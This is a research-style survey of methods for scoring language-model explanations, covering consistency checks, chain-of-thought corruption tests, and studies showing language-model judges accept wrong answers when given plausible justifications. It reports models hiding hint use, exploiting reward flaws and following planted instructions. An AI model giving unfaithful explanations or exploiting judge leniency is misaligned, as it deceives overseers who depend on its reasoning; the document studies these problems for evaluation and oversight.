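# Self-Consistency Checks and Plausibility Judges as Evaluators of Model Explanations

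## Explanations, actions and the scores given to them

Language models often give reasons for what they do. A chatbot that solves an arithmetic problem can write out its steps, and a model that drives a car can output a sentence about the truck ahead together with the path it will steer. The text that gives the reasons is an explanation, and what it explains is an action, such as an answer, a tap on a phone screen or a trajectory. The way a model generates text does not guarantee that the explanation describes what determined the action, so researchers score explanations. They often automate the scoring because human readers are slow and expensive. Some scores measure whether the model's outputs agree with one another. Others are ratings from a second language model. A third approach compares the explanation with something outside the text, such as a log of what the model did.

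### Before the action or after it

A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Asked how many apples John has left after giving away two of his five, the model writes that 5 − 2 = 3 and then answers 3. A post-hoc explanation comes afterwards: the model answers, and then writes down why. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out both orders as sampling steps. With x for the input, e for the explanation and a for the action, they are:

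- Post-hoc: a ~ p(a | x), then e ~ p(e | x, a)
- Chain of thought: e ~ p(e | x), then a ~ p(a | x, e)

The sign ~ means that the model samples the left-hand side from the distribution on the right. In the post-hoc order, the model writes the explanation after the action, so the explanation cannot have caused the action and can at best be an accurate report. In a chain of thought, the model samples the action conditional on both x and the explanation, so the explanation may be a cause. But the model can also choose its action from x alone, so writing the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it influenced the action.

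There is some reason to expect a tighter link between explanations and actions in newer systems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ordinary models prompted to think aloud from reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. Prompted reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as any other output. Reasoning models are typically rewarded for the final answer, so training changes their reasoning text only insofar as it helps them reach that answer. The paper also argues that on hard enough tasks the standard architecture has to use the chain of thought as working memory, so at least part of the computation passes through the text. This argument does not establish how much of the computation does so on easy tasks.

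Some post-hoc explanations are more restricted than free prose. For example, a model can list the words that mattered most to its answer, or propose a change to the input that would have reversed the answer. These explanations are less natural to read but easier to test, because each implies something definite about the model's behaviour.

### What people use the scores for

Explanations can be used for oversight. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, so that a developer can block the response or look at it more closely. When models exploit a flaw in their reward or follow instructions planted on a website, their reasoning often shows it explicitly ("Let's hack"). Because these monitors depend on the quality of the text they read, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that a language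 model score reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the output).

Developers also use scores to debug training. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trains vision-language models on puzzles by reinforcement learning. It periodically shows a fixed judge model the written rationale and the final answer, and asks whether the rationale explicitly supports the answer. The score tended to rise early in training and sometimes drifted down later. The puzzle reward can keep improving during such a decline, so a developer who watches only the reward will miss it. *PuzzleCraft* uses the score only for monitoring and does not include it in the reward.

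Benchmarks are a third use. Agents that operate phone apps are usually scored only on whether each tap or swipe matches the correct one, not on their reasoning. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from NVIDIA, the developers had GPT-5 grade reasoning traces on 2,000 samples. They broke the grading into true-or-false questions about the driving decision, the causal factors and the link between them, and found that the results agreed with human evaluation 92% of the time.

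The same project also uses such scores in training, where the most is at stake because an error in a reward shapes the model itself, while an error in a benchmark misranks some models. One stage of *Alpamayo-R1*'s training is reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the quality of the reasoning (graded by a large reasoning model), the agreement between the reasoning and the driving action, and the quality of the trajectory.

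### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the vocabulary for judging explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) adapts these definitions to language models that explain themselves. A plausible explanation is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and a faithful one "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". Plausibility depends on how well the explanation matches human reasoning and faithfulness on how well it matches the model's, so an explanation can have one without the other.

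Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, with the explanation that it relied on white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The physician accepts this explanation because it sounds medically reasonable. If the prediction actually depended on the day of the week of the appointment, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation such as "because the appointment is on a Tuesday" would have been faithful but implausible, and the physician would have known to discard the prediction.

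Users don't always need a faithful explanation. A student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model memorised the answer. The harm comes when a reader mistakes a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

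This distinction leads them to two rules for measuring faithfulness. The measurement should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because people cannot see the model's reasoning and would not need the explanation if they could. It should not use human-provided correct answers (gold labels) either, because a method must be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and a gold label shows only what the model should have done.

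An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is instead of a yes or no.

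*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still uses these two terms to divide the evaluation of explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies measure plausibility by human ratings or by similarity to a human-written explanation. It adds that the result depends on the reader, because technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor would spot an invented fact.

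A plausibility judge is a language model that stands in for a human reader and scores an explanation's coherence, soundness or persuasiveness. Such judges are now common enough in training and evaluation that *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests whether explanations can change how they judge answers. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about human readers seems to apply to these judges too, because a judge model that sees only the text has no better access to the other model's reasoning than a person would.

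### Two meanings of self-consistency

A consistency check tests whether a model's explanation agrees with its other outputs, on the same input or on altered ones. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate it with a hiring decision. A model reads a résumé and answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. The user then asks for an edit of five words or fewer that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The user submits the edited résumé in a new session, since in the old one the model might answer yes merely because the user had just asked for a yes. If the model answers yes in the new session, the explanation passes the check.

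Madsen and colleagues call this a "self-consistency check". The name is easy to confuse with self-consistency, a technique for getting better answers that Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). That technique samples many chains of thought for one question and keeps the most common answer. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

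Self-consistency decoding takes a vote over the final answers from many chains of thought and ignores the reasoning that led to them. Forty chains could give forty incompatible reasons for the answer 18, and the vote would still be unanimous. The vote is therefore evidence about whether an answer is right, but it does not test any explanation.

### What goes into each score

Besides x, e and a, this report uses r for an external reference, S for a score and R for a test of agreement. An external reference is something outside the explanation against which a researcher can score it: a tool log, the state of the environment, a known correct action, or a measured causal effect. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses R(u, v), which is 1 if v is consistent with u and 0 if it is not. The paper studies models that take in images and text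 and output physical actions. In one of its examples, a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The model writes that the lane is blocked and the next one is clear, and the car changes lanes.

| Score | What it asks in the case of the fallen tree |
|---|---|
| S(x, e), plausibility judge | Does the text fit the scene and reason soundly? |
| S(x, e, a), plausibility judge that also reads the action | Is the text a good justification for this lane change? |
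| R(e, a), consistency check | Does the trajectory change lanes, as the text implies? |
| Outputs compared across inputs, consistency check | If the text names the tree as the reason, does the car stay in its lane once the tree is gone from the image? |
| S(x, e, a, r), reference-based score | Do the text and the trajectory match an expert driver's manoeuvre, or a record of what happened? |

Scoring without r is reference-free. One limit of S(x, e) is that it does not take the action a as an input, so changing only the action cannot change the score.

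The last two rows differ only slightly. The comparison is a consistency check if the altered input comes from the explanation, as in the résumé example. If a researcher instead varies the input independently of the explanation and measures which features change the action, the result is a causal effect and can serve as r.

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) score phone agents' reasoning and actions against a known correct action, r. At each step, an evaluator model infers the action f(e) that the reasoning implies. It also receives the screenshot and any history, because it needs the screen to interpret reasoning such as "click the confirm button below". The reasoning scores 1 if f(e) = r, and the action scores 1 if a = r. They call it an execution gap when the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent takes a wrong one, and a reasoning gap when the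 agent takes the correct action after reasoning that implies a different one. R(e, a) would register a mismatch in both cases without showing whether the reasoning or the action was wrong.

However, this kind of reference conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule about gold labels. If an agent's reasoning implies the wrong tap and the agent then makes that tap, its reasoning and its action both score zero, even though its explanation may be perfectly faithful. The objection does not apply to a log or a measured effect, because it records what the model did rather than what it should have done.

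### The question that divides the positions

People disagree about what must go into a score for it to carry information about why a model acted, partly because they disagree about what "why" means. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs. To test this, an observer is shown the model's answer with and without the explanation, to see whether the explanation improves predictions about a similar input. On this view, faithfulness concerns the model's behaviour across inputs, so no one needs to look inside the model.

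Foutter and colleagues distinguish this behavioural faithfulness, which a researcher can assess from observed outputs, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the written reasoning actually produce the action. To test mechanistic faithfulness, a researcher intervenes on the reasoning. If "lane keeping" is overwritten with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right. They show that a mechanistically faithful model would pass every consistency check, but that a model can also pass them all while computing its action without using the text. The first finding relies on the strong assumptions that the checks never err and that each step of a faithful model depends only on the step before it.

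Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that existing tests measure only whether outputs agree with each other. Sun (2026) still considers the question open, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and check the metrics against it.

Adding more inputs to the score does not by itself resolve this. Suppose the car went around the fallen tree only because the vehicle ahead of it did. The text is sound, the trajectory matches it, and an expert driver would also have changed lanes, so S(x, e), R(e, a) and a score against the expert's manoeuvre are all high. A second run with the tree edited out and the vehicle ahead still changing lanes would show that the explanation is wrong, because the car would still change lanes.

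## The case for consistency checks

Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, but they can test what an explanation implies about the model's behaviour. If a model rejected a job candidate because of her biology degree, changing the degree should change the decision. If two words in a film review determined the model's rating, it should not be able to reach the same rating with those words hidden. Researchers can find out whether either prediction is false by running the model again with the changed input.

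A consistency check also needs only text. Madsen and colleagues point out that many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text, which rules out older tests that rely on confidence scores. The check meets both of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for measuring faithfulness, because it doesn't use anyone's opinion of the explanation and a model can pass it while giving a wrong answer.

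A model that both decides and explains may be able to pass consistency checks, because the same weights produce both outputs and the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the decision. Madsen and colleagues also allow that a model might pass without any self-knowledge, by imitating how people decide and explain so well that the two agree. They would still call its explanations faithful, because their standard is whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour.

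### Asking the model what would change its answer

Madsen and colleagues restrict the model to explanations that imply a specific next answer. The hiring example is their counterfactual check. The edited résumé implies that the candidate would have received a "yes" if not for the biology degree, and a "no" in the new session refutes this.

Suppose the model had rejected the candidate for belonging to a women's chess club, which Amazon found in 2018 to be a negative signal in a hiring system, but claimed that a different degree would have changed its decision. The second answer would still be "no", and the check would show that the explanation was false. A pass is evidence that the new degree was enough to change the decision, but it doesn't show whether removing the chess club would have changed it too.

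For the feature-importance check, the model lists the words that are necessary for determining the answer. The researchers replace those words with "[REDACTED]" and ask again, this time allowing the answer "unknown". The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. It fails if the model still can, because the model then did not need the words it listed. Llama 2 (70B), for instance, classified a review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly as negative and listed "awful" and "worst". With both words redacted, it still answered "negative", perhaps because the reviewer also complained about Kelly's Irish accent.

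The redaction check has the same pass rule, but the model blacks out the words itself. The model could pass by blacking out every word, which would be a faithful but useless explanation, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. The results resembled those of the feature-importance check, which is some evidence that models don't fail merely because text full of redaction marks is unfamiliar to them.

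The counterfactual check does not score the size of the edit, a flaw that the Ned Kelly review also illustrates. The researchers asked Llama 2 for a positive version with as few edits as possible, and it rewrote nearly the whole review as praise. The explanation still passed, because the new session classified the result as positive. A reader learns almost nothing from such a rewrite about which part of the original mattered. An edit limited to five words, as in the hiring example, is much more informative.

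Madsen and colleagues also discarded every input that the model had misclassified. Otherwise, a model that had classified a positive review as negative could return it unchanged when asked for a negative version and still pass the check.

On the remaining inputs, the results depended heavily on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Llama 2 (70B) gave faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews. It gave faithful lists of important words only when judging whether a text entails a statement and when answering simple questions about a short story. Mistral 7B was much better than the other models at naming the words that mattered in film reviews, and Falcon 40B was best at redacting them. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 (70B), the only model on which the researchers tried it. They concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general, and that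 free-form explanations, which these checks can't test, deserve no more trust than explanations that can be tested.

A failed check is weaker evidence about a model's capabilities than a passed one, because another prompt or another sample might have produced a faithful explanation. Failures still matter to ordinary users, because someone who asks once and gets an unfaithful explanation cannot know whether a different wording would have worked. Madsen and colleagues consider even one failing prompt pattern a significant problem.

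Researchers still use the counterfactual check, in altered forms. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) edit a free-text explanation so that it supports a different answer, then give it to the model in a new session with the original question. The explanation passes if the model switches to the new answer. This seems to me a different test, because a model that defers to any text in its prompt would pass it. In the paper, the check disagrees with a composite faithfulness score on about half of the explanations. Part of that disagreement may arise because the paper labels only the top quarter of composite scores as faithful.

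### Changing the input and reading the explanation

Madsen and colleagues let the model propose the change. Two groups had already published tests in 2023 in which the researchers choose the change and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A, followed by a new multiple-choice question. The test checks whether the model's answer differs from the one it gives after ordinary examples, and whether its written reasoning accounts for any change. If the answer moves to A and the reasoning never mentions the pattern, the explanation fails because it omits something that influenced the answer. *BeHonest* (2024) later reused the material, which covers 13 reasoning tasks. Its 1,928 questions exclude any whose correct answer is A, so a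 model cannot be right by following the pattern.

The models followed the pattern, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models. It adds that later work on reasoning models documented cases where a model denied seeing any hint while its answer demonstrably used one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the pass rule, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

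Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the search for influential changes. They trained an editor model to insert a few words into an input so that the prediction changes. If W is the set of inserted words, x′ the new input, and a′ and e′ the new answer and explanation, the rule is:

- If a′ ≠ a and e′ mentions nothing in W, then e′ is unfaithful.

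In one example, the model's input says that a man in a black suit is playing in an orchestra, and the model classifies whether this supports the statement "A tall person in a suit." It outputs "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. After the editor changes "suit" to "blue suit", the model outputs "contradiction", with the explanation that a man is not a tall person. The word "blue" changed the answer, but the explanation is still about height.

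The researchers ran the test on small models trained to explain their answers, using three datasets. Combining the editor with random insertions, they found such a failure for up to 37% of test items on the dataset with the orchestra example, and up to 52% and 59% on two datasets of common-sense questions. These figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful, because a better editor would find more failures and an explanation that omits one influence may still describe others correctly. The inserted word might also have influenced the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. The researchers expect this to be rare but did not test it.

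Their other test works backward from the explanation to an input. A faithful explanation should contain enough to produce the same answer, so the researchers build a new input out of the stated reasons and compare the two predictions. If the predictions differ, the stated reasons were not sufficient for the decision, and the explanation fails. One model answered "neutral" and explained that people talking doesn't mean they are having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the first entails the second. On one of the common-sense datasets, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed, depending on the type of model. The test needs hand-written rules for turning an explanation into an input, which the researchers could not write for their third dataset.

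### Corrupting the reasoning

When a model writes its explanation before its answer, a researcher can alter the explanation without changing the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a 175-billion-parameter model's explanations in four ways on eight multiple-choice tasks.

| Intervention | Outputs compared | What counts as a pass | Unfaithfulness it can expose |
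|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off partway | Answers from the partial and the full reasoning | The answer often changes | The model had settled on its answer before finishing the reasoning |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Answers with and without the mistake | The answer often changes | The model ignores what it has written |
| Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | Accuracy with dots and with no reasoning | The dots bring no gain | The extra text gives the model room for computation that it doesn't state |
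| Paraphrase the reasoning | Accuracy with the original and the new wording | Accuracy stays about the same | The wording carries information that a human reader can't see |

A question about television sets shows how inserting a mistake works. In a population, 30% of people own a set, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplies the two percentages and finds that 7.2% of the population owns at least four. When the researchers change 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model follows the altered text and gets 6%, which isn't one of the options, so it picks 4.67% instead.

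The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three science datasets, two of school questions and one of elementary facts. This suggests that the answer to the science questions was mostly determined before the model began to reason. The model passed the test with dots on every task and the paraphrasing test on almost all of them.

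A model can rely heavily on its written reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves its accuracy. On a logic exam, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. In a further test, models of several sizes added up lists of numbers. The reasoning affected the answer less when the model was larger and the sum was easier, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps has less need of them.

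Lanham and colleagues say that passing each test can rule out one way of being unfaithful, but that they do not know whether their list of ways is complete. Madsen and colleagues also question the test that inserts mistakes, because a model might treat "2 + 3 = 6" as a typo and silently correct it. The model would then fail the test even though it had read the reasoning closely.

The original tests give rates for a whole task. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapted three of them to judge single explanations. In one, the reasoning after step i counts as unfaithful if replacing it all with filler leaves the answer unchanged. This rule is harsh because a faithful chain of thought that ends by restating its conclusion would fail it.

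Later measures use the same basic idea but compare different things. CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns its observer test into a score called the Normalized Simulatability Gain.

### The proposal to optimize for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also train models to be self-consistent, beyond testing them for it. They say that standard training scores each output separately, while many faults become visible only when someone compares outputs. For example, a model that agrees with whatever the user believes can look sensible in every conversation. The fault appears when two users with opposite beliefs ask the same question and each gets the answer they wanted.

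They therefore define a consistency function φ over sets of inputs and outputs. In its simplest form φ is 0 if the outputs stand in the right relation to each other and −1 if they don't. Training then maximises

L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is an ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average of φ over the model's sampled outputs, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

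Chain-of-thought faithfulness is one of their cases. Someone builds a second input x′ by changing the factors that the reasoning e described as decisive, and the model answers it with a′. In the notation used here, their function is

φ(x, e, a, x′, a′) = 1[e explains the difference between the two cases] − 1

The bracketed term is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In the example of the car that changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason, φ is 0 if the car stays in its lane once the tree is gone. If it changes lanes anyway, φ is −1, and training would push the model away from producing that combination of outputs.

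Training can close such a gap between description and behaviour by changing the description to fit the behaviour, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or by changing the behaviour to fit the description, which they call self-alignment. Only self-description makes explanations more accurate about the model as it was before training. Pres and colleagues expect each method to help the other, because a better-behaved model is easier to explain and a model that can identify its own faults provides information for correcting them.

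Pres and colleagues answer several objections, including that the proposal merely moves the difficulty into writing φ. They reply that recognising an inconsistency is much easier than writing a consistent answer from scratch, so a language model can do the checking. I find this only partly convincing for explanations, because whether e "explains the difference" is often a matter of interpretation, and a language model judging it may be swayed by how well e is written.

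Another objection is that a model could become consistent by never committing to anything. The paper accepts this danger and keeps L in the objective because of it. It also accepts that consistency may reduce accuracy somewhat, but considers the trade-off worthwhile where people need to audit a system. It concedes that consistency between behaviour and explanation "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", and that a model could be consistently deceptive. The hope is that deception becomes harder to sustain as more outputs have to agree. The paper is a proposal and reports no training experiment of its own.

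### Supplying what the model called missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, applies the same logic to a common kind of explanation. When asked why it ruled out an option, a model often cites a fact missing from the option's description. The obvious test is to add the fact and ask again.

In one item, the question is which of two films had the director who died later, and the model is given short profiles of six films. Llama-3.1-8B picks one of them, and its explanation for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* is that the profile doesn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then adds a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010. The sentence is false, copied from another film's profile with the title swapped, but it supplies the information that the explanation described as missing. The model now picks *The Hole in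 the Wall* and cites the new sentence, although this is not one of the two films in the question. When Rastogi instead adds an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, the model keeps its first choice and gives the same reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall*.

The irrelevant sentence controls for the possibility that any edit would change the model's choice. As a further control, Rastogi adds each of the two sentences to an option that the model never mentioned and that also lacks the fact. In every case, Rastogi records whether the model now chooses the edited option. When rerun without edits, the model repeated its original choice on all 1,264 items, so chance variation can't explain the switches.

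The results are odds ratios over matched pairs. In the first column below, only the named fact changed the choice on 25 items and only the irrelevant sentence changed it on 7, so the odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57. The p-values in brackets are corrected for running twelve tests.

| Comparison | Three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
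| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | 3.57 (p = 0.021) | 1.67 (p = 1.00) | 2.13 (p = 0.149) |
| Named fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 2.83 (p = 0.243) | 3.25 (p = 0.245) | 4.40 (p = 0.017) |
| Named fact, rejected against unmentioned option | 1.89 (p = 0.243) | 0.83 (p = 1.00) | 2.04 (p = 0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected against unmentioned option | 2.11 (p = 0.349) | 1.22 (p = 1.00) | 4.00 (p = 0.0008) |

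The 3.57 is the best evidence that stated reasons have some effect on the choice, and it holds when any one model is removed. But the comparison that Rastogi designed the study to detect, the named fact at the unmentioned option in the four-option run, was not statistically significant. It was significant with six options, but only because of one model. The strongest result, which does not depend on the stated reason, is that the same irrelevant sentence moves the choice more when it is added to the option that the model had rejected by name. Rastogi suggests that this option may simply be the runner-up, which any disturbance would affect first. Before any edit, the models gave it about twice the probability of the unmentioned option.

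The effect is also small in absolute terms, since the 25 items come from a run of about 380. A fail is hard to interpret here, because a model can name one missing fact without implying that it would choose the option once that fact is supplied. The model that edited the résumé, by contrast, was asked for exactly the change that would produce a yes.

Rastogi concedes that the positive result has several other possible explanations. The added fact may make an option more noticeable, or the model may prefer sentences that state a relation of any kind or detect that the text has been edited. In the questions about dates, a new date can change which answer is right, so some switches might be a proper use of new evidence. The named facts also read more fluently in context than the irrelevant sentences. Among the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell from 3.57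 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The named facts also mentioned a competing option more often than the controls did, but this did not inflate the effect, which grew when Rastogi left those items out.

In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile already contained that fact. Those explanations were false, and a reader could have caught them by checking the profile given to the model, without running the model again.

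## Language-model judges and how well they detect false explanations

A plausibility judge assesses whether an explanation makes sense, and it can evaluate hundreds of explanations in the time a person needs for a few. Consistency checks don't assess this. For example, cutting a chain of thought short can show that the answer depended on the text even if the text is nonsense.

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow, and asked whether the physics in each program was valid. The researchers had reversed a sign in one program. The agent correctly answered that this program was invalid, but it blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which contained no error. The agent would have received full marks if only its verdict had been scored. A language-model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that the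 agent had blamed the wrong calculation and missed the reversed sign.

The judge graded 488 explanations of this kind, all for correct verdicts. Of those that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote with its reasoning mode on, 31% identified none of the real defects and 21% made a false claim about the code. To check the judge, an expert graded 20 of the explanations without seeing the judge's grades. The two agreed on whether an explanation identified none, some or all of the defects in 18 of the 20 cases (95% interval 70–97%), on whether it identified at least one in 19 (76–99%), and on whether it made a false claim about the code in 18 (70–97%).

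The audit covered only 20 cases, and high agreement was easy to reach. The expert found that 17 of the 20 explanations named at least one real defect, so a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with the expert 17 times. The judge also saw the valid version of each program and a human annotator's note on the expected symptom, which many judges don't have. The audit is some evidence that a judge can match an expert when it has a reference to compare against, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without one.

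### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric judging

A pointwise judge scores one candidate at a time. It usually takes the question, the model's answer and the explanation as input, and returns a label or a number. It has no other candidate for comparison, so the score depends partly on how lenient the judge is.

A pairwise judge is given the question and two candidate explanations, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. Leniency matters less here because it benefits both candidates. But the verdict is only relative, so the better of two false explanations can still win. The order of the candidates can also affect the verdict, so researchers often randomise it.

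In rubric judging, the developer writes criteria or specific questions in advance, and the judge answers each one. The judge in Berman and colleagues' study filled in a form like this. A rubric works with one candidate or two, and the developer can supply reference material, such as the valid program. A rubric can also be reference-free, as when it asks how complete an explanation is and the judge sees only the explanation.

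In any of these formats, a judge without a reference has to either work out the right answer itself or rely on the explanation it is judging.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* measures how much judges rely on the explanation. Its benchmark, JUPE, holds the image, the question and the answer fixed and changes only the accompanying text. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judge models then rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", without seeing a reference answer. The two lower ratings count as rejections.

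The judges rated each answer on its own and also with different kinds of supporting text. These were a plain justification written afterwards, the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer, and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, such as threats and expert endorsement. One plain justification was that Ethiopia is second lowest on a chart of national incomes because, at the right-hand edge, its line ends just above Pakistan's, which is the lowest. This justification would sound just as reasonable if the lines ended in a different order.

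| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |

Plain justifications lowered judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and chains of thought lowered it by 13.8. The researchers call this plausibility capture. Deliberate persuasion had a similar effect, at 12.5 points, and the techniques with more persuasive rhetoric were no more effective than the others. Judges also accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. They accepted only 10% when meaningless filler text was added instead, so most of these reversals can't be explained by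 the change in the prompt alone.

Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the explanations made judges accept more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Without an explanation, the average judge rejected about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted about 64 of the 84 correct ones. With a plain justification, it rejected about 29 and accepted about 73, so it made 12 more mistakes on wrong answers and 9 fewer on correct ones. A developer who relies on the judge to catch wrong answers would therefore notice a larger decline than the accuracy figure shows.

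### Discrimination and leniency

The last two columns of the table use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts answers in general. The theory assumes that the judge gives each answer an internal score for how correct it looks, and accepts the answer if the score exceeds a threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the judge can't tell them apart. The measure c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a negative c means that the judge is biased towards accepting answers.

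Let CRR be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (correct rejections) and IRR the share of correct answers that it rejects (incorrect rejections). Then

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion lies. Without explanations, the average rates give z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain justifications, the two values are −0.533 and −1.146, so d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The judges got no worse at telling right from wrong answers, but they became more willing to accept both.

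The researchers also calculated the measures for each judge and averaged the changes, and the results were similar. Plain justifications lowered c by an average of 0.39 and chains of thought lowered it by 0.45, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The average changes in d′ were +0.04 and +0.09, respectively. Their intervals include zero and are wide (−0.16 to +0.26 for plain justifications), so the data don't rule out a modest gain or loss in discrimination.

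A d′ of 0.54 is also a low baseline. Even without explanations, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. GPT-5.4 mini rejected only 17.7% of them, perhaps because it had written them.

Two controls test which property of the explanations affects the judges. The vacuous explanation is fixed filler text that mentions "key visual elements" without naming any. It made judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08, so the mere presence of an explanation doesn't produce the effect. The mismatched explanation is a chain of thought from another question in the same domain, such as a passage about disease in Tajikistan attached to a question about a different chart. It raised c by 0.95 on average and made all 14 judges stricter. They rejected 74.5% of wrong answers but also 54.0% of correct ones, although the prompt asked only whether the answer was correct. The judges evidently read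 the explanations closely enough to notice one that doesn't fit the answer, though they are much worse at noticing one that fits the answer but not the image.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient when given explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and slightly more with them. Its c rose by 0.11 or 0.12 whether the text was a plain justification, a chain of thought, a persuasive argument or filler, so the content made almost no difference to c. It was also the judge least affected by mismatched explanations.

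GPT-5.6 Luna seems to have benefited from the explanations. With plain justifications, it rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer correct ones, and its d′ rose by 0.50. However, filler raised its d′ by 0.29, so much of the gain may have been unrelated to the content of the explanations. Luna also started close to guessing, with a d′ of about 0.17. On a second set of images, which tested whether judges could locate objects, its verdicts shifted in the same direction as those of the other judges.

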